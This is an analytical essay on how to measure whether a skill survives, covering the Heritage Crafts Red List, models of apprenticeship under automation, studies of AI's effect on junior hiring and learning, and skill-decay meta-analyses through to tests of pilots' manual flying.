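The association contacted about 700 organisations and individuals between May 2016 and January 2017. It asked for the number of skilled craftspeople and trainees, how endangered they thought the craft was, and what threatened it. The association had set up a wiki for craftspeople to fill in, but few did, and most of the information came by questionnaire, email or phone. Some crafts had no representative body to ask. Some respondents counted part-timers and hobbyists, while others counted only people who made a living from the craft. For the 2025 edition, the association contacted more than 900 organisations and individuals, according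 to Heritage Crafts' *The Red List of Endangered Crafts*, and again combined objective criteria, such as the numbers of craftspeople and trainees, with subjective ones, such as training opportunities and market trends.

Bertram chose not to set a fixed number of practitioners for any category because the number is hard to establish and the number needed varies between crafts. The report gives only a rough guide that a craft with fewer than five practitioners is likely to be critically endangered and one with more than a hundred is likely to be viable.

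The second reason would hold even if the counts were perfect. Twenty people in their forties who can each train a successor in two years are in a far better position than twenty people in their seventies whose craft takes ten years to learn, yet a single threshold would put both crafts in the same category. The drawback of having no rule is that an outsider can't check why a craft with thirty practitioners is endangered rather than viable, and two assessors might reasonably disagree. The rough guide is best used to pick out cases that need a closer look, and most cases will fall between five and a hundred practitioners.

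Heritage Crafts' *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions* (2025) reports that the organisation assessed 285 crafts for the 2025 edition. It classed 72 as critically endangered, 93 as endangered and 115 as currently viable. The other five are presumably the crafts it calls "extirpated", meaning extinct in the UK.

### Is the list getting worse?

The first edition had 17 critically endangered crafts, so the number has more than quadrupled in eight years. But *Heritage Crafts at Risk*, from the Museum of English Rural Life, records that the first edition covered only 169 crafts. The figures for the years between come from the Heritage Crafts Association's *The HCA Red List of Endangered Crafts* (2019) and, for 2023, from Salvo's *Endangered crafts*.

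| Edition | Crafts assessed | Critically endangered | Share | Endangered | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 169 | 17 | 10% | 45 | 37% |
| 2019 | 212 | 36 | 17% | 70 | 50% |
| 2023 | 259 | 62 | 24% | 84 | 56% |
| 2025 | 285 | 72 | 25% | 93 | 58% |

If the share had stayed at 10%, the 2025 edition would have had about 29 critically endangered crafts instead of 72, so the longer list directly explains only part of the rise. Adding crafts can also raise the share if the later additions are rarer than the crafts already listed, which seems to have happened. In 2019 the association added 51 new entries and classed 16 of them, or 31%, as critically endangered, three times the share in the first edition. This is what one would expect, since people compiling a list tend to think of common crafts such as carpentry before rare ones such as making paper moulds.

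Crafts that move between categories are better evidence of decline, because they were already on the list. Six moved into the critically endangered category in 2019. Between 2023 and 2025 three did, while nine others were newly listed in it, according to the Institute of Historic Building Conservation's *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (2025). Even a move can reflect better information rather than a worse situation, as Bertram warned from the start. The crafts are probably declining, but much more slowly than a rise from 17 to 72 suggests.

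Anyone who copies this system for another field should keep a fixed panel, reporting each time how the functions on the original list have fared separately from those added later. Otherwise they will find more problems every year simply by looking harder.

The list also measures something narrower than a government or a bank would want to know, because it classes a craft as viable if enough people can pass it on, whether or not there are enough to do the work. Bertram classed thatching as currently viable for the UK in 2017. Historic Environment Scotland's *Risk register in development to tackle heritage skills crisis* puts the number of trained thatchers in Scotland at fewer than ten, while demand for traditional building skills is growing rapidly. Both statements can be true, since thatchers in England could keep the skill alive without working in Scotland.

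A craft can also depend on another craft, so a count of its own practitioners can miss a threat to it. Papermaking was viable in 2017, but some respondents told Bertram that too few people could make the moulds it needs. Ron MacDonald, the last practitioner of paper mould and deckle making, died that year, and the 2019 edition lists his craft as extinct.

### Why a master may not take a trainee

Skilled people who could teach often don't, usually for financial reasons. Bertram's respondents said that training someone takes the craftsperson's time and money, with little funding to cover it. Earlier research had found that 78% of people working in heritage crafts in England were self-employed, so most have no larger business to absorb that cost. Salvo also reported, for the 2023 edition, that craftspeople could not afford to step away from production to train successors.

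Colleges used to carry some of the cost. Respondents said that courses had closed and that the surviving ones had shifted from making things to design and theory. Some crafts have no formal qualification because too few students would take one for an awarding body to cover its costs. That leaves short courses, often of one or two days, which are popular in some crafts but lead few people any further. The teachers may have little training themselves, so a craft can keep many teachers and students while its most difficult techniques disappear. Such a craft has many entrants and completions but a throughput near zero.

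Weak demand discourages both teaching and learning a craft. Some craftspeople told Bertram they felt it was unfair to bring newcomers into work that would not support them, and newcomers who do train may find no job afterwards. In some crafts, most of the people who want to learn are middle-aged or retired. Someone who reaches the standard at 62 and works until 72 provides ten years of work, while someone who reaches it at 27 may provide forty, so a craft that recruits only retirees needs about four times as many recruits as one that recruits people in their twenties.

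Evidence from Scotland suggests that demand alone does not keep a craft going. Historic Environment Scotland reports growing demand alongside a serious lack of training opportunities, and blames low awareness that the work is a viable career. Unless the price of a roof covers the cost of training new thatchers, more customers may even keep the existing thatchers too busy to teach.

### When machines do the beginners' work

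Masters have traditionally recovered the cost of teaching from the trainee's work. Suppose a trainee's simple tasks are worth £18,000 a year to a workshop, the trainee earns £12,000, and teaching costs the master £5,000 in lost production. The master gains £1,000 a year. If a machine can do the same tasks for £6,000, the trainee's work saves the master only £6,000. The master would then lose £11,000 a year at the old wage, and would break even only at a wage of £1,000. The apprenticeship has become unprofitable even though the master can teach as well as before and the trainee is just as keen to learn.

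Garicano and Rayo (2025) study how AI affects whether an apprenticeship between one expert and one novice is viable. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, extends the question to a whole economy, where novices who lose one apprenticeship can look for another.

In Ide's model, everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. An expert produces output by combining their own skill with N routine tasks. Machines do I of these tasks and novices do the rest, so each working expert takes on N − I novices, a number Ide assumes is greater than one. Novices learn by working beside an expert, and in the next period they have exactly that expert's skill.

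Because each working expert trains more than one novice, not every expert is needed to teach. The weakest attract no novices, so their methods die out while the best methods spread. Output then grows from one generation to the next by a factor of $(N-I)^{\theta}$, where θ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when a few experts are far better than the rest. Everyone else catches up with the best experts faster when those experts take more novices.

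Then a new technology lets machines do Δ more of the tasks. Each expert now takes fewer novices, and output compared with what it would have been, t generations later, is

$$\frac{\tilde{Y}_t}{Y_t} = \left(\frac{m}{h}\right)^{\Delta}\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{N-I}\right)^{-(1-\theta)}\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{N-I}\right)^{\theta t}$$

where m is the productivity of a machine at a routine task and h that of a novice. The first term is the gain from using a better tool. The second is a further gain, because novices whom the top experts no longer need go to weaker experts who previously had no staff and can now produce. Both gains are immediate and permanent. The third term starts at one and shrinks with every generation, because those same novices learn from weaker experts and later teach what they learned.

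Ide illustrates this with N = 2.7, I = 1, Δ = 0.5, θ = 0.5 and machines twice as productive as novices. With those values, automation raises output by about 68% at first. Output then falls 16% per generation relative to the path without automation, and is just below that path after three generations. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the damage would go unnoticed early on, since for two generations the economy is still richer than it would have been without automation.

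In the model, novices can't prevent this by paying the best experts to keep them on, because they have no savings and no bank will lend against know-how that it can neither inspect nor repossess. All they can offer is work at a low wage. At the top firms the wage is already as low as it can go, which Ide interprets as very long hours for the pay. When machines do the routine work better than novices, that offer loses most of its value.

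In this scenario, no novice loses a job. The numbers of trainees and completions stay the same while the quality of teaching falls, so headcounts of trainees should record who teaches them. If automation goes so far that experts on average want fewer than one novice each, some novices never train, and the headcount falls.

Ide also notes that the result could reverse if automation reduces the time that supervision takes, because a leading expert may then run more projects and take on more novices in total, which spreads good practice faster. Technologies that create new work for beginners have the same effect. He thinks the early evidence on AI fits displacement better, though he admits that the only evidence on where displaced juniors go is anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. The model also assumes that a novice ends up exactly as good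 as the expert who taught them, which makes the teacher extremely important. Plenty of people surpass their teachers, and Ide relaxes this assumption only in extensions, so I suspect the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### Are beginners' jobs already disappearing?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, then compares employment of workers aged 22 to 25 across the ranking. From November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of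 young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, and the decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. This is roughly the pattern someone worried about training would expect.

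The economists call these patterns descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for the education levels of occupations, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI.

Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Jobs that AI can do are often jobs that people can do from home, so a study can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million online job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they estimated the two effects together, the link between remote work and falling junior hiring remained, while the link with AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also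 fits, because the relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. A working paper by the economist Joshua Mask, described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026), likewise found no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI.

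The mechanism is plausible. The Irish Times' *What if remote working not AI is to blame for weak junior* (2026) explains that beginners need more supervision and learn by watching senior colleagues, which is harder from home. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues (2026) in which younger engineers who sat with experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains after they control for remote work. They also say that exposed occupations had returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap kept widening until mid-2026. That continued widening is the hardest point for the remote-work account to explain, and Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure the number of young people employed, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share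 of hiring, and neither team ran an experiment. Both causes may be contributing.

The dispute over why there are fewer beginners matters less for judging whether a function can be taken back than for choosing a remedy. Whatever the cause, fewer beginners now means fewer practitioners later. Seating trainees beside their seniors would help if remote work is responsible, but would do much less if employers have stopped needing trainees.

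A fall of this size would take decades to show fully in a headcount. If annual intake falls by 19% and stays there, a profession with 40-year careers will have only about 2% fewer members after five years, and 19% fewer after 40.

### Finishing the training without learning the job

Even a steady stream of newcomers may include few practitioners if they train with a machine that does the difficult parts. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this on 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio. A random half could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions to both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors in it.

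The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, although both the paper and Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, report 17. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The gap was widest on finding errors, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. On average, the AI group did not save a significant amount of time.

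A training manager who looked only at completion rates would have drawn the opposite conclusion, because all 26 people with AI finished the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 without it.

How people used the assistant seems to have strongly affected their quiz scores. Four participants who let it write all the code finished fastest, in under 20 minutes, and averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions.

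The experiment has other limits. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of programming experience, so they were new to this library but not to programming. The quiz followed immediately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would grow or close over months of work. The assistant only answered questions in a chat window, while current tools can carry out whole programming tasks. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning even more but did not test them.

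Studies elsewhere also suggest that people learn or understand less when the machine does the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without it by 17%. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel and Klünder (2026) asked 35 students, academics and developers to write programs with and without a chat assistant and then search the programs for planted faults. On average, participants found 11% more faults in code they had written without the assistant, and worked 20% faster on it.

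The results differ when the learner does the work and an AI system coaches. The same review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), reports a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, which is a large effect. So a training programme that uses AI does not necessarily produce fewer practitioners, and a manager has to test people without AI to find out.

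Such a test needs supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. The researchers got reliable results only after they moved to another recruitment platform and could check screen recordings. A certificate from an unsupervised online exam is therefore weak evidence that its holder can work without AI.

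The effect on a forecast can be large. Suppose a third of the newcomers in the imaginary trade that gains 24 lasting recruits a year can do the job only with the tool. The trade would then be heading for about 330 practitioners instead of 492, with no change in its enrolment, completion or employment figures.

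## Measuring how fast an unused skill fades

A headcount also goes out of date because people forget. After a programmer moves to another department, or software takes over the search for adenomas, the person who did the work is still around but becomes less likely to meet the standard with each month away from it. Deciding whether they still count requires measuring how quickly the skill fades.

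The half-life that matters for taking a function back measures how fast people forget a skill. Business writers use the phrase "half-life of a skill" to describe how fast demand for it falls. 360Learning, which sells training software, defines it as the time a skill takes to lose half its value or relevance to an organisation or a job, and consultancies often put this at about five years. Demand can outlast memory. For example, a COBOL programmer who retired ten years ago may have forgotten much of a skill that banks still want.

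### How a decay study works

Researchers teach people a task, test them at the end of the training, keep them away from the task for a set time and then test them again. Suppose trainees score an average of 50 out of 100 before a course, 80 at the end and 65 after six months without practice. The course added 30 points and the trainees have lost 15, or half of that gain, so the half-life for this group is six months.

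Retesting a skill also gives practice in it, so an average over several attempts mixes forgetting with relearning. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gives the example of a golfer who takes ten putts after a long break. The first stops two feet from the hole and the rest stop within six inches. If the nine later putts all stop exactly six inches away, the average miss is just under eight inches, about a third of the first miss.

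Whether the first attempt or later ones matter more depends on the task. A rider who wobbles for a minute after years off a bicycle comes to little harm, but a patient in cardiac arrest may die while a rescuer regains the rhythm of chest compressions. To find out whether people could take over without warning, testers should record the first attempt separately from later ones.

Repeated retests cause a similar problem. If the same people return after one month and again after six, the first retest refreshes the skill, so the six-month result understates how much it fades without practice. Tatel recommends retesting one group only after the first gap, another only after the second, and a third both times to show how much the extra test helped. Few researchers do this because it needs many more volunteers.

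Careful people may also slow down after a break to avoid mistakes, so a test that counts only errors shows no loss, and a test that measures only time exaggerates it. Of the 1,352 before-and-after comparisons that Tatel collected, 378 showed people performing better after the gap than before. Most of those gaps lasted a week or less, but 122 were longer, and people don't normally improve at a skill by not using it for a month. Relearning during the retest probably explains some of these cases, and unrecorded practice explains others. In 16 of the 122, people got faster but less accurate, or slower but more accurate. Some of the rest must be due to chance. Tatel concludes that the average losses are probably underestimates.

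People who return for a retest may differ from those who don't. In one study in the collection, 13,176 people finished the training and 726 took the first retest. Tatel's statistical method allows for unequal group sizes, but it can't correct the bias if those who returned were the ones who felt confident.

A study of skill decay in a real job should also test colleagues who kept doing the task. If endoscopists who stopped for a year find fewer adenomas than before, they may have lost skill or their patients may have had fewer adenomas, and only a comparison with doctors who carried on would show which.

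### What the reviews found

Studies score tasks in seconds, errors, points or distance from a target, so a reviewer has to convert the results to a common unit, usually the standard deviation, which measures how widely a group's scores are spread. Suppose trainees average 80 at the end of a course, with a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about two thirds of the trainees scored between 70 and 90, and about 16% scored below 70. If the average falls to 70 after a gap, the group has lost one standard deviation, and the typical member is now at about the 16th percentile of the end-of-course scores. A trainee who started at the 90th percentile and lost the same 10 points would now be at about the 61st.

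*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin* and the largest of its kind, pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement, such as surgical techniques, sports and handling equipment. For each month without use, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations, while speed and scores that mixed the two each fell by 0.06. Half of the gain from training was gone after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed scores. Tatel's dissertation covers the same number of reports, gives the same monthly rates and describes the method in more detail.

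Standard deviations don't show how many people still pass, which makes them awkward for counting practitioners. In the example above, if the pass mark is 70, 84% of the trainees pass at the end of the course and 50% after the gap. If the pass mark is 60, the same loss takes the pass rate from 98% to 84%. Employers need pass rates, but Tatel had to leave out studies that reported only those, because an average loss can't be calculated from them. For example, de Ruijter and colleagues (2014) found that only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it.

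Two earlier reviews covered a wider range of skills, including mental ones. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 data points from 53 articles. It found almost no loss immediately after training and a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. Tatel reproduced these results by length of gap, with a slightly smaller loss for gaps of over a year, and then applied the same method to studies of movement skills published up to 1998. The table gives the loss in standard deviations, with the number of data points in brackets.

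| Time without use | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, accuracy of movement skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

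The middle column shows a larger loss after a week than after two months only because each row contains different studies of different tasks. The studies with short gaps included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly. The well-known loss of 1.4 standard deviations after a year is based on three data points.

Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, left out most artificial tasks and focused on training that organisations might give. The average loss across 111 results from 35 manuscripts was 0.38 standard deviations. It was 0.08 for gaps of less than a day and between 0.24 and 0.84 for longer ones, with no clear linear relation between gap length and loss. However, longer gaps went with greater loss in a regression that also accounted for the kind of task.

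This conflicts less with the straight-line decline in the 2025 review than it seems to. Wang had no results for gaps longer than 180 days, and over the first six months Tatel's line for accuracy goes only from 0.25 to 0.72, which is within Wang's range. Differences between tasks could easily hide a trend of that size over so narrow a range of gaps.

### Why a half-life can mislead

Tatel fitted a straight line, in which people lose the same amount of accuracy each month. A line from 100% of the gain through 50% at 6.5 months reaches zero at 13 months. The word "half-life" comes from radioactive decay, where the same fraction disappears in every equal period. If accuracy faded that way, with a half-life of 6.5 months, a quarter of the gain would remain after 13 months and an eighth after 19.5.

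That line isn't quite Tatel's either, because Tatel's line starts below 100%. If G is the gain from training, a the loss that the line already shows when the gap begins, and b the loss per month, the share of the gain that remains after t months is

$$R(t) = 1 - \frac{a + bt}{G}$$

For accuracy, G is 1.49 standard deviations, a is 0.25 and b is about 0.078 before rounding. Setting R to one half gives

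$$t_{1/2} = \frac{G/2 - a}{b} = \frac{0.745 - 0.25}{0.078} \approx 6.3 \text{ months}$$

which agrees with the published 6.5 allowing for rounding. The same calculation gives about 13 months for speed and 11 for mixed scores, so the published half-lives do come from straight lines. At 13 months, the accuracy line leaves about 15% of the gain.

| Months without use | Line from 100% through the half-life | Tatel's fitted line | Exponential decay |
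|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 68% | 73% |
| 6 | 54% | 52% | 53% |
| 9 | 31% | 36% | 38% |
| 12 | 8% | 20% | 28% |
| 13 | 0% | 15% | 25% |
| 15 | below zero | 5% | 20% |
| 24 | below zero | below zero | 8% |

Which curve is right makes little difference for gaps of up to about nine months. It matters a great deal for longer gaps, as when an organisation hopes to call back people who stopped two years ago, but the evidence is thinnest for those gaps. Of the 493 gaps in Tatel's main analysis, 44% were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year.

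The fitted line can't be right for long gaps. At 24 months it gives a loss of 2.12 standard deviations, more than the 1.49 that people gained, so trainees would be worse than before they took the course. Tatel tried curves, but for speed and mixed scores they fitted no better than a line. For accuracy they fitted better, but they implied that people start improving again after some length of gap, so Tatel rejected them as implausible. The line also gives a loss of 0.25 at the very start, as one would expect if the skill fades quickly at first and then more slowly. I suspect accuracy does fade this way, though the data are too scattered to establish it.

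The half-life also depends on how much people learned, so two training programmes can have very different half-lives even if their students forget at the same rate. Mixed scores had a bigger initial drop than accuracy and then fell at a similar rate, but their half-life is much longer, mainly because the average gain was 2.47 standard deviations instead of 1.49. More than 80% of the mixed results came from medical and dental tasks, at which beginners may have been especially bad. In the straight-line model, a course that taught twice as much accuracy, with the same initial drop and monthly loss, would have a half-life of about 16 months instead of 6.3.

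The published numbers are also less certain than they look. Tatel's 95% confidence interval for the monthly loss of accuracy runs from 0.06 to 0.10, which would put the half-life between about five and eight months. For speed, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.11, which would put the half-life between about seven months and more than three years. These half-life ranges are rough because they keep the gain and the starting drop fixed, but if an employer plans around a half-life of 13 months for speed, the true figure could easily be half or double that. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation between results for accuracy and 5% for speed.

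Unpublished studies add to the doubt. On average, they reported larger losses of accuracy than published studies, 0.53 standard deviations against 0.35. But their losses grew by 0.09 less per month than those in published studies, so they seem hardly to have grown with time.

For these reasons, a single half-life is a poor way to report whether a function can be taken back. It is better to give the share of people who still meet the standard on their first attempt after three, six, 12 and 24 months, and to leave a blank for any interval nobody has tested.

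### Novices and veterans

Most of these results come from people who had recently learned a task, often in a single course. Psychologists commonly divide learning into three stages. Learners first think through the rules, then apply them with fewer mistakes, and finally do the task almost automatically. Few people reach the last stage during training, Tatel notes, but an endoscopist with twenty years of daily practice has reached it.

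Suppose the endoscopist is five standard deviations better than a beginner, compared with 1.49 for the average trainee in the accuracy studies. If she loses 0.08 a month, as trainees do, half her advantage will be gone after about two and a half years. If she instead loses the same share of her advantage each month as trainees do, half will be gone after 6.5 months. We can't tell from the studies of trainees which assumption is better, or whether either is right.

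She also starts further above the standard. If the standard is two standard deviations above a beginner, she can lose 60% of what she learned and still be a practitioner, while a trainee who barely passed may drop below it in weeks. The time until she stops counting as a practitioner is therefore different from the half-life of her skill, because it depends on where the standard is set.

Experts get worse without practice. Annett, Wilson and Piech (1981), in *Research Report—Skill Loss, Part I*, call it a myth that nobody forgets how to ride a bicycle, and note that highly skilled athletes and musicians agree they need continued practice to stay at that level. But a concert pianist who stops practicing for a year may no longer be good enough to perform in concert and still play better than most piano teachers.

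The only reliable way to measure how fast a skill fades is to test experienced practitioners who stopped using it a known time ago. This is harder than testing students, because those who stopped early may have been worse to begin with. Old appraisals or test scores help, if they exist, because the tester can compare each person with their own earlier performance.

### What speeds up or slows the loss

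How fast a skill fades depends heavily on the kind of task. Arthur and colleagues found that people lost 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. Wang found the greatest loss on tasks with moderate mental and minimal physical demands, and the least on tasks with high physical and low mental demands. The 2025 half-lives cover only skills with a substantial element of movement, so they don't apply to COBOL programmers. Judging by the two earlier reviews, programmers might forget faster than those half-lives imply, although a bank's interest rules are much easier to remember than nonsense syllables.

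A programmer who returns after three years has another problem, because her colleagues will have changed the programs while she was away. A test on the current system measures both what she has forgotten and what she never knew. Testing her on the version she used to maintain would separate the two and show whether she needs a refresher course or a briefing on the changes.

People also keep realistic skills longer than artificial ones. In Tatel's analysis, the monthly loss of accuracy was 0.11 standard deviations smaller for real-world tasks than for laboratory tasks. That difference is larger than the average monthly loss of 0.08, so the average combines two quite different rates, and the half-life of 6.5 months is probably too short for real jobs. Speed also declined more slowly on real-world tasks, but that difference could have been due to chance.

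Skill at complex tasks also seems to last longer, possibly because learning them takes more attention and effort or because their parts support one another in memory. Tatel found this effect with all three measures of complexity when scores combined speed and accuracy, but with only one when scores measured accuracy alone and none when they measured speed alone. Real-world tasks were also more complex than laboratory tasks, so nobody knows how much of the benefit comes from complexity itself.

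For years, reviewers expected people to forget fixed sequences, such as the checks before a flight, faster than continuous tasks, such as keeping a moving target in view. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite and suspected the reason was that most of the continuous tasks in their collection were mental. Wang found the expected difference, and Tatel found it clearly only for mixed scores. The distinction is hard to apply to a whole job because many jobs contain both kinds of task, as when a surgeon adjusts to bleeding while following set steps.

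Reviewers generally agree that deeper learning slows forgetting, but the evidence is weaker than their agreement suggests. Driskell and colleagues (1992) pooled studies of overlearning, which means continuing to practise after first reaching the required standard, and found a moderate benefit of 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues wanted to check this, but 87% of the studies they analysed didn't contain enough information to tell how far people had overlearned. Tatel tested whether the number of practice trials or the size of the gain affected the rate of loss, but neither analysis was very informative.

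The timing of practice may matter as well. Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007), in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, trained 192 people for about 17 hours on a simulation of modern naval warfare and tested them after eight weeks without it. Those who had practised with longer breaks between sessions retained more than those who had practised in concentrated sessions. Some participants also watched video clips of good and bad play during the eight weeks, which helped them adapt to new situations afterwards. The study is more relevant to office work than most, because the simulation required planning and allocating resources rather than dexterity. But eight weeks is short compared with the years that a delegated function may go unpractised.

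Occasional practice is the remedy that employers can control most easily. In Tatel's data, people who had some chance to use the skill during the gap lost accuracy more slowly, by 0.06 standard deviations a month, which is most of the average monthly loss of 0.08. There was no clear benefit for speed. But practice was not assigned at random in these comparisons. Some studies only gave medical students access to a simulator, and the keenest students may have used it most.

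In many of these cases the "practice" was an earlier retest, which suggests that an employer who tests lapsed practitioners every year also slows their forgetting a little. This makes annual testing more useful, but it also makes the tested group unrepresentative. If a hospital tests the same 20 of its 200 lapsed endoscopists every year and finds that they have kept most of their skill, the other 180 may have lost more.

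### How quickly people relearn

A lapsed practitioner who fails on the first attempt may still take far less time to retrain than a newcomer takes to train. The earliest evidence comes from psychologists who experimented on themselves. Tatel describes how Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for two years and 35 days, and then retrained for 11 days. If he was back at his old level by the end, relearning took 22% of the original time, a saving of 78%. Another group of researchers learned to type by practising daily for five months, and one of them, Hill, tested how fast he could relearn the skill after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. Swift also gave two people 42 days of juggling training, tested them monthly for five months and again after 18 months, and retested one of them after six years.

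In these experiments, people started below their old level but regained it faster than they had first reached it. That is encouraging, but only a handful of people took part, several of them were testing their own theories, and typing and juggling are simple compared with running a bank's computers. Evidence from the army is less encouraging. According to Henik and colleagues (1999), cited by Tatel, tank crews who didn't practise forgot the procedures for operating a gunner's position or missile launcher, and simple refresher exercises often failed to restore them.

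A better measure would track each person through refresher training. An employer would test lapsed practitioners before retraining, test them again after every session, and record how long each takes to reach the performance standard. Those who never reach it should stay in the calculation, just as dropouts belong in an estimate of time to competence. Arthur, Day and colleagues found that ability and motivation only weakly predicted who would retain and regain the skill, so an employer can't safely replace testing with guesses about who will relearn quickly.

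Suppose a function normally takes five years to learn, and a hundred people who stopped doing it two years ago all fail a surprise test. A count of current practitioners would be zero. If those people need three months of refresher training on average, the organisation could have most of them back within a year, provided it has enough trainers. If they need three years, it is not much better off than if it had to train beginners. The surprise test can't distinguish these cases, so an organisation with time to prepare should measure how long relearning takes. One that would have to take over overnight should care mainly about how people perform on their first attempt.

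### When a whole team forgets

Tests of individuals don't capture all the ways an organisation can lose a skill. Suppose a task needs five specialists, each with a different role, and after a year without practice each has an 80% chance of still meeting the standard. The chance that all five do is 33% (0.8⁵). If the organisation has three people for each role and needs only one of them, the chance that it can fill every role rises to 96%. A team can therefore lose its ability sooner than its typical member does, or much later, depending on how many people can stand in for each other.

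This calculation assumes that people forget independently of one another, which is optimistic if they all stopped on the same day because the same machine replaced them. It also leaves out coordination. Five people who can each do their part may still be slow or clumsy together if they haven't worked as a team for years, so someone has to test the team on the whole job as well as each member separately.

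An organisation also loses people. If a hundred practitioners stop practising, ten leave within a year, and 60% of those who remain still meet the standard, the organisation has 54 practitioners. Refresher training might bring back most of the 36 who stayed and forgot, but it can't replace the ten who left. A manager who knows only that output fell by 46% after the gap can't tell how much of the fall came from forgetting and how much from departures, and would be wrong to blame it all on forgetting.

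The same caution applies to estimates of organisational forgetting that rely on productivity records. When output per hour drops after a pause in production, workers may have lost skill, experienced staff may have left, or the firm may have changed its product, equipment or suppliers. To isolate forgetting, researchers need to know who was working at each point and whether they were doing the same job as before.

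Tatel cites a study by Brevig and colleagues (2015) to support the observation that medical facilities that perform a procedure more often tend to provide better care when they do it. That fits the idea that teams need regular practice, but patients and referring doctors also seek out good hospitals, so high quality may bring in the patients. A stronger test would follow the same hospital through a period when it did few procedures and record its results as the work resumed, along with any changes in staff.

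## Testing people who hold the job but no longer do the task by hand

Airline pilots hold current licences and fly every week, so a headcount includes all of them and a record of time away from work shows no gap. But an autopilot does most of the steering and a computer does most of the navigating. To find out how many pilots could fly to the standard without that help, somebody has to test them with it switched off.

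Early research on forgetting looked at people who had stopped flying altogether. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), in *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills*, taught two groups to fly a simulator, gave one group twice as much training, and tested both after four months away from it. People still controlled the aircraft well, and any decline was too small to matter in flight. They had forgotten more of the procedures, the separate steps a pilot carries out in order, and that loss was large enough to matter.

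Pilots in automated cockpits still fly. They can turn the automation off now and then to practise, and airlines expect them to monitor it, which might keep their skills fresh. They may also have relied on automation for decades, so results after a four-month break from a simulator are a poor guide to their abilities.

### Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. Each pilot did all the flying, while a second pilot working with the researchers carried out routine requests but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

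To test hand control, the researchers varied how much automation the pilots used. With full automation, the autopilot steered, the autothrottle set the engine power, and the flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls, was on. In the middle condition, pilots steered by hand but kept the flight director and autothrottle. In the hardest condition, called flying on raw data, they steered and set the power themselves using only the basic instruments. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned height, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale.

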